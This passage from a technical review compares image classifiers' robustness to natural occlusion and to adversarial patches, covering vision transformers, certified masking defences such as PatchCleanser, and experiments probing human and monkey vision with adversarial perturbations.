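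How well robustness to natural image degradation predicts robustness to worst-case perturbations depends on which models are compared. Among adversarially trained networks, the two goals rarely conflict, and ImageNet-C results can narrow the choice before running attacks that need more compute. When adversarially trained networks are compared with ordinary ones, the network that does better on corrupted images will often do worse under attack.

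Even a high correlation would be of little use for choosing among ordinary networks. A network that is more robust than one that fails under nearly every attack can still offer little protection, and a rank correlation doesn't show this because it ignores the size of the scores. *RobustBench* (2020) keeps separate leaderboards for l-infinity attacks, l2 attacks and common corruptions, so a buyer can often look up both attack and corruption results instead of inferring one from the other.

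The performance lost to adversarial training is also visible only in the scores themselves. An ordinary ConvNeXt-L from the comparison by Liu and colleagues labels 84.3% of clean images correctly and scores 55.4 on ImageNet-C. The adversarially trained version labels 78.1% correctly and scores 40.7, but it keeps about 60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. If nobody is likely to attack the system, the ordinary version is the better choice.

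## Occlusion and clutter against adversarial patches

An object that blocks part of a view replaces some pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. The worst-case version of this is an adversarial patch, a small region that an attacker fills with whatever pixels cause an error. Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Out of the Box*, call it a "maximally difficult" occluder. The large comparisons of published networks contain little evidence on either natural occlusion or adversarial patches.

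### The patch threat model

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write the attacked picture as

$$x' = r \odot x + (1-r) \odot z,$$

where $r$ is 0 inside the patch and 1 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $z$ is any content the attacker likes. The attacker also chooses the position, and may know the network's weights and the defence. Most studies allow one square patch and assume that the defender knows roughly how large it can be. People can see such a patch, but an attacker can print it and stick it on a real object.

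A square of 32 by 32 pixels covers 2% of a 224 by 224 image and contains 3,072 numbers. If the image is mid-grey, filling the square with black and white changes it by an l2 length of 27.7, which is 55 times the usual l2 budget of 0.5. If the decision boundary is flat and its normal direction $w$ is spread evenly over the image, an attacker who sets each number to 0 or 1 according to the sign of $w$ moves the image 4.0 towards the boundary. Random values in the same square typically move it only 0.04. If the boundary were 0.23 away, practically no random patches would cross it, but all of the attacker's would.

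The half-space formula doesn't describe occlusion, and it can't predict robustness to patches either. It gives an l2 distance, but a patch attacker has no l2 limit. Even for a flat boundary, robustness to a patch would depend on how much of $w$ falls inside it. Any evidence of a link therefore has to come from testing the same kinds of network on both occlusion and patches.

### Networks built for occlusion

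Compositional networks are a natural place to look, because their designers built them to recognise partly hidden objects. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the last layers of an ordinary network with a model of how the parts of each class are arranged. It classifies a picture as follows:

1. The earlier layers turn the picture into a grid of feature vectors, each describing one area.
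2. For each class, the model estimates how probable each vector is at its position in the grid.
3. It makes the same estimate with an outlier model, learned from photographs that contain none of the objects.
4. Where the outlier model fits better, the network treats the position as blocked and uses the outlier score.
5. The class with the highest combined score wins.

An occluder can therefore remove evidence for the right class but can't count heavily against it. Kortylewski and colleagues report large gains over ordinary networks on artificially covered objects and on photographs of partly hidden vehicles, even when the training set had no occluded images.

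Cosgrove and colleagues then attacked networks of this design. The table shows results for Sparse-RS, which randomly searches for a patch's position and pixels using only the network's outputs. The patch covered up to 10% of the picture for PASCAL3D+, a set of object photographs, and 1% for German traffic signs. "Fooled" is the share of correctly classified pictures on which the attack succeeded.

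| Network | Objects: clean accuracy | Objects: fooled | Signs: clean accuracy | Signs: fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (VGG-16) | 98.8% | 99.6% | 95.2% | 92.6% |
| Trained on patch attacks | 96.0% | 75.4% | 95.5% | 79.4% |
| Compositional | 98.2% | 18.0% | 61.7% | 43.9% |
| Compositional, tuned and combined with an ordinary network | not reported | not reported | 93.0% | 75.8% |

On object photographs, the compositional network was far more robust, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also did best against Texture PatchAttack, which places ready-made textures on the image. One patch fooled it 7.8% of the time, compared with 91.6% for the ordinary network. The advantage shrank with more or larger patches. Eight patches with the same total area as the single patch fooled it 49.2% of the time, and patches covering half the picture fooled it 71.8% of the time.

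Traffic signs are harder because many differ only in a digit. The plain compositional network misclassified over a third of clean signs. When Cosgrove and colleagues raised its accuracy close to the ordinary network's, it lost most of its protection against patches. Under the Sparse-RS attack, the modified network classified about 22% of signs correctly, compared with 20% for the network trained on patches. The test used 1,000 signs, so that difference could be due to chance.

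Cosgrove and colleagues reported no white-box attacks. They chose attacks that need only the network's outputs because these work on any architecture and are more likely in practice. But the low success rates could partly reflect a search that got stuck. Wherever the outlier model fits the image better than every class's model does, all classes get the same score, so an attacker can't tell which small changes to the patch would help. An attack that used the weights might find patches that imitate another class's parts closely enough to fit that class better than the outlier model. In one example, Texture PatchAttack inserted wheels and the network still treated them as occluders, but that attack wasn't designed to get around the outlier model.

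The link to occlusion also rests on two separate papers. Cosgrove and colleagues did not report accuracy under natural occlusion for the networks they attacked.

### Transformers on dropped, corrupted and adversarial tiles

Vision transformers allow a more direct comparison. They cut a picture into tiles, typically 196 of 16 by 16 pixels, and each layer updates every tile with a weighted average of all the tiles. The weights, called attention, depend on the picture. A convolutional network such as a ResNet instead applies the same small filters everywhere.

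In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out random tiles in ImageNet pictures. With half the tiles gone, the transformer DeiT-S still labelled 70% of pictures correctly, while a ResNet-50 of similar size got 0.1% right, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. A larger DeiT kept 37% accuracy with 90% of the tiles missing. The transformers also did better against a universal adversarial patch, a single patch that has to work on every picture, so in these tests the ranking under random damage matched the ranking under attack.

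The ranking reversed when Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, controlled the training and used a stronger attack. They trained DeiT-small and a ResNet-50 with the same recipe, and did the same for the smaller pair of DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18. For natural damage, they applied the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity to randomly chosen image tiles. For adversarial damage, they ran up to 10,000 white-box attack steps on the pixels of one to four tiles, with no limit on how much each pixel could change. The figures are the share of damaged pictures that a network misclassified, counting only pictures that both networks in a pair had originally classified correctly.

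| Damage | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted tiles | 3.7% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| 96 corrupted tiles | 18.2% | 7.4% | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| All 196 tiles corrupted | 49.8% | 38.9% | 61.3% | 55.9% |
| 1 adversarial tile | 30.6% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
| 2 adversarial tiles | 59.3% | 95.4% | 73.8% | 95.8% |
| 4 adversarial tiles | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |

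DeiT-small misclassified 1.8% of images when random corruption covered 16% of the image area, but 61.5% when an attacker controlled 0.5% of it. In both model pairs, the transformer did better on every natural test and worse on every adversarial one.

Gu and colleagues trace both results to attention. The weight that tile $i$ gives to tile $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_k \exp(Z_{ik}/T)},$$

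where $Z_{ij}$ is a score computed from the two tiles' contents and $T$ is normally 1. In their visualizations, naturally corrupted tiles got low weights and so had little influence, whereas adversarial tiles drew attention to themselves. With 197 entries in the sum (the tiles and one summary entry) and equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.5%. Raising one score by 5 lifts its weight to 43%, so a single tile can dominate the average. With $T = 2$ the same increase gives only 6%.

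When Gu and colleagues raised $T$ in a trained transformer, the model became more robust to adversarial tiles and lost little clean accuracy. This is better evidence than the visualizations because the experiment directly manipulates the suspected cause. A tile-based network without attention was about as robust as a ResNet, and so were Swin transformers, which restrict attention to small windows.

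The two papers' findings differ partly because they used different attacks. A universal patch can't be fitted to one picture, and Gu and colleagues considered universal attacks too weak to fool networks through a single tile. The papers also trained their networks differently. Gu and colleagues found that two normalization techniques alone could greatly change how easily a patch fooled a ResNet-18, so differences between networks trained with different recipes may not be due to architecture.

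Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, found a similar reversal between two kinds of attack. Their attack picks the tile that receives the most attention in an early layer, then changes it to raise both the classification loss and the attention the tile attracts. With one tile changed, DeiT-S was 16 percentage points less accurate than ResNet-50, but it was almost 19 points more accurate under a PGD attack that could change every pixel only slightly. Robustness to one kind of worst-case perturbation therefore doesn't reliably predict robustness to another.

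The transformers' weakness depends partly on where the patch lies. A patch aligned with the tile grid fooled DeiT-small 61.5% of the time, compared with 47.9% for an unaligned patch. Shifting a finished patch by one pixel made it almost useless, though Gu and colleagues found the same for ResNets. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) proposes a way to make patches that don't need alignment.

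### Clutter and crowding

Clutter surrounds the object with other things but leaves it visible. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos pasted an object from one photograph into another and ran object detectors, which locate and label objects, on the result. Moving the pasted object slightly could change its label and the labels of other objects elsewhere in the picture.

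In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?* (2017), Volokitin, Roig and Poggio placed distracting objects beside the object to be recognised. Networks trained on isolated objects lost accuracy as the distractors became closer and more numerous, and adding distractors to the training images did not solve the problem. A network with finer resolution near the centre of the image did better, but only when the object was near the centre.

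Neither study tested its networks against adversarial patches, and no published work seems to compare the same networks on both crowding and patches. Moving a pasted object around an image resembles a very weak patch attack that searches over positions but not pixels. A network that fails this test is probably vulnerable to patches too, but passing it is only weak evidence of robustness to them, since a real attacker also chooses the pixels.

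### Certificates from masking

Robustness to occlusion does protect against patches when a defence is built on it. PatchCleanser covers parts of the picture with blank masks and compares the network's answers, in the same spirit as voting over noisy copies. It works with any classifier:

1. Choose a set of masks such that any allowed patch lies entirely under at least one of them.
2. Classify the picture under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that label.
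3. Otherwise, take each answer that differs from the majority. Keep its mask in place and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all the resulting answers match it, return that label.
4. If no answer passes, return the majority label.

Xiang and colleagues show that three masks are enough to hide a patch two pixels wide anywhere in a "picture" that is a row of six pixels. Mask A covers pixels 1 to 3, B covers 3 to 5, and C covers 4 to 6. If the picture shows a dog and the patch lies on pixels 1 and 2, only A hides the patch, and the classifier's answers under A, B and C might be "dog", "cat" and "cat". Because the answers disagree, the defence checks the minority answer, "dog", by keeping A and adding each mask in turn. The patch stays hidden throughout, all the answers are "dog", and the defence returns "dog".

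The attacker could try to confuse the check by making the model predict "fox" under mask B. But adding mask A to B hides the patch, and the model then predicts "dog", so "fox" fails the check.

Xiang and colleagues prove that no patch of the allowed size can make the defence return a wrong label if the network labels the clean picture correctly under every mask and every pair of masks, here A, B, C, AB, AC and BC. The masked pictures can't all get the same wrong label in the first round, because the mask that hides the patch gives the right one. A wrong label can't pass the second round either, because one of the second masks hides the patch. The defence uses the majority label only if no minority label passes, and the right label always passes if it is in the minority, so the majority label must then be right.

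On a 224 by 224 picture with a 32 by 32 patch, six mask positions along each side give 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels. To certify the picture, the network has to classify all 666 masked versions correctly, with up to 16% of the picture hidden. As with noise, average accuracy doesn't determine how many pictures can be certified. A network that errs on about seven of the 666 versions of every picture has an average accuracy of 99% but can't be certified on any picture.

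*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares several defences on ImageNet. The table gives certified accuracy for square patches of three sizes, and clean accuracy from the 2% setting. PatchGuard is an older defence that limits how much of the image each feature depends on.

| Defence and network | Clean accuracy | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard, BagNet | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
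| PatchCleanser, ResNet | 81.6% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| CertMask, vision transformer (as claimed) | 84.5% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% |

With PatchCleanser, the transformer does better than the ResNet, although undefended transformers did worse under strong patch attacks. PatchCleanser uses the transformer's ability to recognise images with parts missing, and its second mask exposes answers that depend on the patch. The transformer and the ResNet differ in size and training, so architecture may not explain the whole gap.

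CertMask's higher figures need more caution. It uses only one round of masks, which makes it much faster, and guarantees that at least six of them hide any patch. But this doesn't guarantee a correct vote, because the attacker still controls the answers under masks that leave the patch visible. Its best certified accuracy for a 3% patch, 78.6%, came when only one mask was guaranteed to hide the patch, and PatchCleanser needs its second round for that situation. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double masking to images with several labels, still treated PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for single labels.

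Training on occlusion can greatly raise these guarantees. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) notes that PatchCleanser already fine-tunes its classifiers on images with regions cut out. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic signs with two normally trained networks and a 2.4% patch. Training that accounted for the masks raised this to 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Against actual patches, the defence had made the normally trained networks slightly less accurate, because they misread masked signs. After the new training, accuracy under attack rose to 80.9% and 85.7%. Each setting had only one training run. The attack targeted the undefended network, so the certified figures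 are more reliable than the accuracy under attack.

These guarantees cover only patches that the masks can hide. A larger patch, or a second one elsewhere, needs a different set of masks, and no mask can fully hide a faint perturbation spread over the whole picture. The certificates also require the true label, so they apply to a labelled test set but not to individual pictures in use. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify pictures that may already contain a patch when the system receives them.

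## Evidence from human and monkey vision

People can recognise objects that are dim, blurred or half hidden, and the visual areas of their brains have many recurrent connections. Many researchers think the two facts are related, and some have suggested that recurrence also protects people from adversarial perturbations. There is good evidence, much of it indirect, that recurrence helps brains with degraded images, but nobody has shown that it protects them from adversarial perturbations.

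Most of the experiments concern the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas that runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). A simple linear classifier can identify objects from activity in IT.

### Late responses to hard images

If the brain passes a degraded image through its recurrent connections several times, its response should take longer to develop. Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, recorded from inside the human brain and found that responses to partly visible objects came later than responses to whole ones. From these recordings, behavioural tests and a recurrent model, they argue that the brain plausibly uses recurrence to process such images. According to *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, earlier studies found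 a delay of about 50 to 100 milliseconds.

A delay alone is weak evidence of feedback, because a faint signal also travels more slowly through a purely feedforward chain. The order in which areas respond is more informative. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*, a review of how the brain fills in the hidden parts of objects, describes recordings in which V2 neurons responded to occluded objects 30 milliseconds before V1 neurons. V1 comes before V2 in the chain, so the V1 response probably depended on feedback.

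Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical...*, found hundreds of images that people and monkeys recognise but feedforward networks get wrong. They compared these with control images that the primates found equally easy. In monkeys, the object could be decoded from IT activity about 30 milliseconds later for the images the networks failed on than for the controls. Because the images were matched for difficulty, a faint signal is a less likely explanation for the delay. But very deep feedforward networks also predicted the late responses better than shallower ones did, as one would expect if extra layers can substitute for extra time steps.

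Late activity doesn't show which circuit produced it either. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* notes that IT responses to a still image change over time, and that several kinds of circuit could be responsible.

### Masking

Backward masking disrupts visual processing rather than only measuring its timing. The experimenter briefly shows a picture, replaces it with a high-contrast pattern (the mask), and asks what the picture showed. Researchers usually reason that the picture's first forward pass stays ahead of the mask, but feedback about the picture reaches early visual areas after they have started responding to the mask.

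In *The Limits of Feedforward Vision*, Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly (2012) found that masking partly occluded and low-contrast pictures harmed recognition of heavily degraded objects more than recognition of clearer ones.

Rajaei and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, also recorded viewers' brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They tested how well a classifier could identify the object from these recordings. Masking reduced the accuracy of both the classifier and the viewers, but only when the objects were occluded. The drop in the classifier's accuracy occurred between 185 and 237 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

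*Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* covers a wider range of image manipulations. Masking significantly lowered people's accuracy on the eight hardest manipulations, but not on the nine they handled with over 90% accuracy.

These results fit the idea that recognizing degraded images requires recurrence, but masking does not isolate recurrence, partly because short viewing also weakens the forward pass. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* reports that when people viewed rapid streams of pictures, the first wave of brain activity peaked earlier if each picture appeared for less time. The researchers interpret the earlier peak as a sign of early disruption. Feedback can also reach the visual area below in as little as 10 milliseconds, according to *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object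 recognition under challenging conditions*, so there may be no purely feedforward period for a mask to leave intact.

Masking can also harm recognition of ordinary pictures. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, people viewing everyday objects on natural backgrounds were right about 79% of the time when the mask followed after 17 milliseconds and 88% when it followed after 600 milliseconds. Guessing would give 50%.

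A mask can impair recognition of degraded images more than whole ones even when no recurrence is involved. Suppose a purely feedforward observer identifies an object correctly whenever its evidence for the right answer is above zero. The evidence varies randomly between trials, averaging 3 standard deviations above zero for whole objects and 1.2 for occluded ones. If a mask cuts both averages by 30%, accuracy falls from 99.9% to 98.2% on whole objects and from 88% to 80% on occluded ones. Accuracy on whole objects falls less because their average evidence started far above zero. The MEG result is harder to explain this way because the loss came well after the first responses, but it does not rule out slow feedforward processing.

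### Silencing prefrontal cortex

Kar and DiCarlo (2021) provide more direct evidence in *Fast recurrent processing via ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is needed by the primate ventral stream for robust core visual object recognition*. They used a drug to silence parts of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which lies outside the ventral stream but exchanges signals with it, and recorded from IT while monkeys identified objects. IT activity more than 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared became less informative about the object, and the monkeys did worse on the images that IT normally resolves late.

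This is better evidence than timing or masking because the experimenters disabled part of a recurrent route without changing the picture. A general loss of attention would probably have harmed performance on all images, not mainly the late ones. But the experiment tested only one route and provides little evidence about lateral connections or feedback within the ventral stream.

Recurrence may matter mainly for difficult images. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* acknowledges that the first IT responses already identify objects despite limited clutter and changes in position, size, pose and lighting.

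### Perturbations made on networks and shown to people

Researchers cannot run PGD on a person because they do not have the brain's weights. Most instead make perturbations that fool networks and test whether the same perturbations also affect people. These transferred attacks can find human weaknesses that networks share, but may miss others.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to make transfer to humans as likely as possible. They attacked ten networks at once, each with an added first layer that blurs the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. The perturbation changed each colour value by up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels, eight times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. It was visible, but it did not change what people saw in the picture when they had time to look.

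Thirty-eight people saw the pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of masks, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The control was the same perturbation turned upside down, which keeps its size but breaks its match with the picture. Most people were less accurate with the real perturbation than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reported a difference in error rate of 4 to 9 percentage points, apparently from the same data.

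The perturbations also pushed people towards particular answers. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong options, such as "cat" and "dog" for an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". In all three groups of classes, they picked the target class more often than chance, which poor image quality alone would not cause.

Veerabadran and colleagues then used smaller perturbations and removed the time limit. They showed two versions of the same picture side by side and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment, one version was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and the original showed neither. The maximum change was between 2 and 16 brightness levels. About 390 people took part in each of three such experiments. They chose the version that the networks predicted 53% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

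Even a change of two brightness levels had a small but reliable effect. In the cat-or-truck design, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the perturbations. People also made few errors when naming a perturbed picture, even at 16 levels. The experiments show that people are sensitive to these perturbations, but not that the perturbations make them misclassify pictures. A slight preference for one picture over another does not count as a failure under the definition of adversarial robustness used for networks.

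The side-by-side design also addresses an objection to earlier work. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people can predict the labels networks give to adversarial images, including collages and patterns that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks was weak and fell almost to chance once they controlled the choice of images and answer options. Some of the agreement came from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues kept both pictures the same and changed only the question, from "which is more like a cat?" to "which is more like a truck?". People's answers changed with the question, so a general preference for one picture can't explain the effect.

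### Larger effects with robust networks

Perturbations made on adversarially trained networks affect people much more than those made on ordinarily trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used PGD on four versions of a ResNet-50, one trained ordinarily and three trained adversarially at l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and asked 119 people to choose among nine kinds of animal.

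Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Those from the network trained with a budget of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers at an l2 length of 30. Changing every colour value by about 20 brightness levels gives a perturbation of that length, while typical ImageNet pictures are about 130 apart in l2 distance. Random changes of the same length do not affect people's answers, so people, like networks, are far more sensitive to aimed changes than to random ones.

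Gaziv and colleagues could also steer people toward a chosen answer. When a perturbation of length 30 targeted a particular animal, people picked that animal about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine options. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, at the same length, had no effect. To cause the same number of errors, a perturbation had to be about twice as long for people as for a second copy of the robust network, trained from a different starting point.

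But these changed answers may not be errors. The right label for a photograph is usually whatever people say it shows, so if most people now see a bird where there was a dog, the perturbation may have turned the picture into one of a bird. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that a perturbation with an l2 norm above 20 can change people's answers just by pasting in a small object. Elsayed and colleagues defined the true label as the one people give when they are not rushed, and recognised that fooling unhurried people would require a different definition.

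The table compares the three human studies. Each l2 length is the largest that its budget allows on a 224 by 224 pixel image.

| Study | Source of the perturbations | Largest l2 length | Viewing | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten networks at once | 48.7 | 63 or 71 ms, then masks | 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped perturbations |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Several networks at once | 3.0 to 24.3 | No time limit | Choice between two versions shifts by 3 to 7 points |
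| Gaziv and colleagues | One adversarially trained network | 30 | 200 ms, no mask | About 90% of answers change |

### Attacks on monkey neurons

Guo and colleagues came closer to a white-box attack by building a model of the neurons they wanted to attack. They recorded from 21 sites in the IT cortex of a monkey and repeated the following steps over six days:

1. Start with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and add a layer that predicts the response at each site.
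2. Run PGD on this model to find the perturbation that should most raise or lower each site's response.
3. Show the monkey the clean and perturbed pictures, and count the spikes (the neurons' electrical pulses) at each site.
4. Retrain the model on the measured responses, and attack it again the next day with new pictures.

Sensitivity here is the average change in a site's response, divided by how much its response normally varies across clean pictures. The attacks became more effective as the model improved. For perturbations with an l2 length of 1, the change in the neurons' responses grew 2.7 times between the second and sixth days. Gaussian noise of the same length had much less effect.

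The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in the last layers of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The gap between the IT sites and the adversarially trained networks is probably larger than measured, because Guo and colleagues attacked the networks using their exact weights and the neurons only through an approximate model.

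Very small perturbations could change which pictures a site responded to. On average, a perturbation of l2 length 4 was enough to make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally did to its favourite. At length 10, such pictures drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, above the 216 that their favourite categories usually produced. In a separate test, people asked whether two pictures were identical could not detect perturbations of length 1. They were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

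The monkey might still have identified the pictures correctly, because recognition depends on many neurons together and an attack on one site doesn't necessarily disrupt the others. To explain why primate vision seems robust when individual neurons are so sensitive, Guo and colleagues suggest that either primate recognition is less robust than it seems, or the brain corrects the errors across the IT population or in a later area.

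Guo and colleagues showed each picture for 100 milliseconds, followed by a grey mask, and counted spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The silencing experiment affected IT activity after 150 milliseconds, so their count left out most of this later activity. If slow recurrent processing removes the effect of a perturbation, their recordings would largely have missed it.

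### Do robust networks see what people see?

Attacks on adversarially trained networks could substitute for attacks on people if the networks classified pictures as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this condition on four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, which keep between 42% and 62% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. For each pair of networks, they searched the outputs of an image generator for pictures that the two networks confidently put in different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 such pictures, with no time limit.

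A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other viewers 85% to 87% of the time, but each network agreed with people on only 49% to 51% of the pictures made to target it.

The four networks had to average 50% agreement with people, because each picture compared two networks and a person's choice could match only one. No network did better than the others, although the design allowed for it. In simulations in which people shared one network's view of the classes, that network agreed with them on 85% to 88% of its own pictures, far more than any of the four did with real people.

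Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, these agreed with an individual viewer 67.3% of the time, while two viewers agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Agreement with people was not significantly related to clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD or network size. With only 17 networks, a rank correlation has to reach roughly 0.5 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate link. All 17 were adversarially trained, so the comparison cannot show whether robust networks agree with people more than ordinary ones do.

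The pictures were also not small perturbations of photographs, and adversarial training does not directly teach a network how to classify such pictures. The results are therefore compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues, since a network can share some of people's sensitivities and still divide the classes differently. They suggest that attacks generated using robust networks may miss weaknesses specific to people. Reznik and colleagues point out that such weaknesses could remain hidden because directly targeting an individual viewer is so hard. Conversely, similarity to the brain predicts adversarial robustness only weakly across published networks.

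### From degraded images to attacks

The usual argument that recurrence protects brains against attack has three premises: recurrence helps brains recognise degraded images, people resist perturbations that fool feedforward networks, and people become more vulnerable to these perturbations when brief viewing and a mask limit recurrence.

People's resistance to transferred perturbations is weak evidence that they would resist attacks aimed at them. Laugros and colleagues found that ordinary feedforward networks also resist transferred perturbations fairly well, even when PGD aimed directly at them almost always succeeds. Someone who could test such a network only with transferred attacks would think it fairly robust.

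Elsayed and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the effect of viewing time. People with more time may be more robust because they can use lateral and feedback connections, in which case recurrence would be a defence. Or they may be just as vulnerable, but to different perturbations, because attacks made on feedforward networks do not transfer to a brain that is using its recurrent connections.

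A third possibility is that short viewing makes a small effect easier to detect. Suppose a perturbation always reduces the evidence for the right answer by 0.3 standard deviations. If a person starts with a margin of 3 standard deviations, the error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. If short viewing has cut the margin to 1, the error rate rises from 16% to 24%. The person is equally sensitive to the perturbation in both cases. Elsayed and colleagues kept the viewing time short partly so that small effects would show up.

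Their evidence on longer viewing is also thin. The only direct comparison they report for people with more time used one picture of a spider and an email survey of 13 people. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one, so unlimited time did not remove the difference. They suggest that the perturbations may partly hide important features of the animals, which would affect people however long they looked.

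Gaziv and colleagues found a much larger effect, which changed little between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds. This is evidence against the idea that looking longer provides protection, but the test was imperfect because they used no mask, so the brain could keep processing a picture after it had disappeared.

The masking and silencing experiments used occluded, low-contrast or otherwise difficult pictures, while the attack experiments used pictures in which the object was fully visible. Filling in a hidden part of an object and ignoring a faint pattern spread over the whole picture may be different tasks. Recurrence could also make an attack more effective. Some recurrent models settle into the stored pattern nearest to their current state. Such a model would correct a small perturbation that leaves its state nearest to the right pattern, but would amplify one that moves its state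 slightly nearer to a wrong one.

The geometric argument doesn't fill the gap. Veerabadran and colleagues note that it applies in principle to any classifier, including a person, because people also mislabel noisy pictures. Suppose someone mislabels 1% of noisy copies of a picture when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would be 1.16 away, less than the change from turning a single pixel from black to white (1.73). None of these experiments found a perturbation that small that reliably made people misname a picture. People's boundaries may be far from flat, or the transferred attacks may have missed the nearest errors. Some of people's mistakes are also lapses of attention, which would not form a fixed set of errors.

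Even if people are more robust than networks, recurrence is only one of several differences that might explain the gap. Veerabadran and colleagues also list richer visual experience, the many purposes that human vision serves, and a better grasp of three-dimensional scenes. The adversarially trained networks in the study by Guo and colleagues had no recurrence, yet their units matched IT neurons in robustness, so recurrence is not necessary for that degree of robustness in single units.

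A more direct test would combine the two monkey experiments. Researchers could fit a model to IT neurons, attack the model, and measure the monkey's recognition errors on the resulting images, repeating all three steps with the prefrontal cortex silenced. They could show degraded pictures in the same sessions. If silencing made the monkey worse on degraded pictures but did not change how large a perturbation was needed to fool it, recurrence through that area would help with degradation but not with worst-case perturbations. If silencing also made the monkey easier to fool, the same circuit would contribute to both kinds of robustness.

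## Recurrent networks tested on degraded and on attacked images

Researchers can remove a network's recurrent connections and use its exact weights to design attacks, an experiment that is hard to run on a monkey. Recurrence helps networks recognise degraded images. Far fewer studies have tested whether it also helps against attacks, and the gains they report may be partly due to weak attacks.

### Gains on degraded images

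Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained small networks on computer-drawn digits. In one task, up to 50 fragments of other digits covered the target. In another, three to five whole digits overlapped and the network had to name them all. They also added Gaussian noise to handwritten MNIST digits. Every network had two convolutional layers. The recurrent ones also had lateral connections, feedback from the second layer to the first, or both, and ran for four time steps.

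In *Recurrent Connections Aid Occluded Object Recognition by Discounting Occluders* (2019), Ernst, Triesch and Burwick trained the same kinds of network to recognise a digit standing behind two to four others in a simulated three-dimensional scene. In *Recurrent Connectivity Aids Recognition of Partly Occluded Objects* (2019), they replaced the digits with 79 household objects. The table gives error rates, and its last three rows are for single-camera pictures.

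| Task | Best feedforward network | Recurrent network, lateral and feedback connections |
|---|---|---|
| Digit under 10 fragments | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Digit under 50 fragments | 29.6% | 9.3% |
| Three overlapping digits | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| Five overlapping digits | 14.0% | 11.5% |
| MNIST digit in the strongest noise | 17.4% | 8.9% |
| Digit behind four others | 51.2% | 45.5% |
| Household object, 20% covered | 3.6% | 3.3% |
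| Household object, 80% covered | 51.7% | 50.2% |

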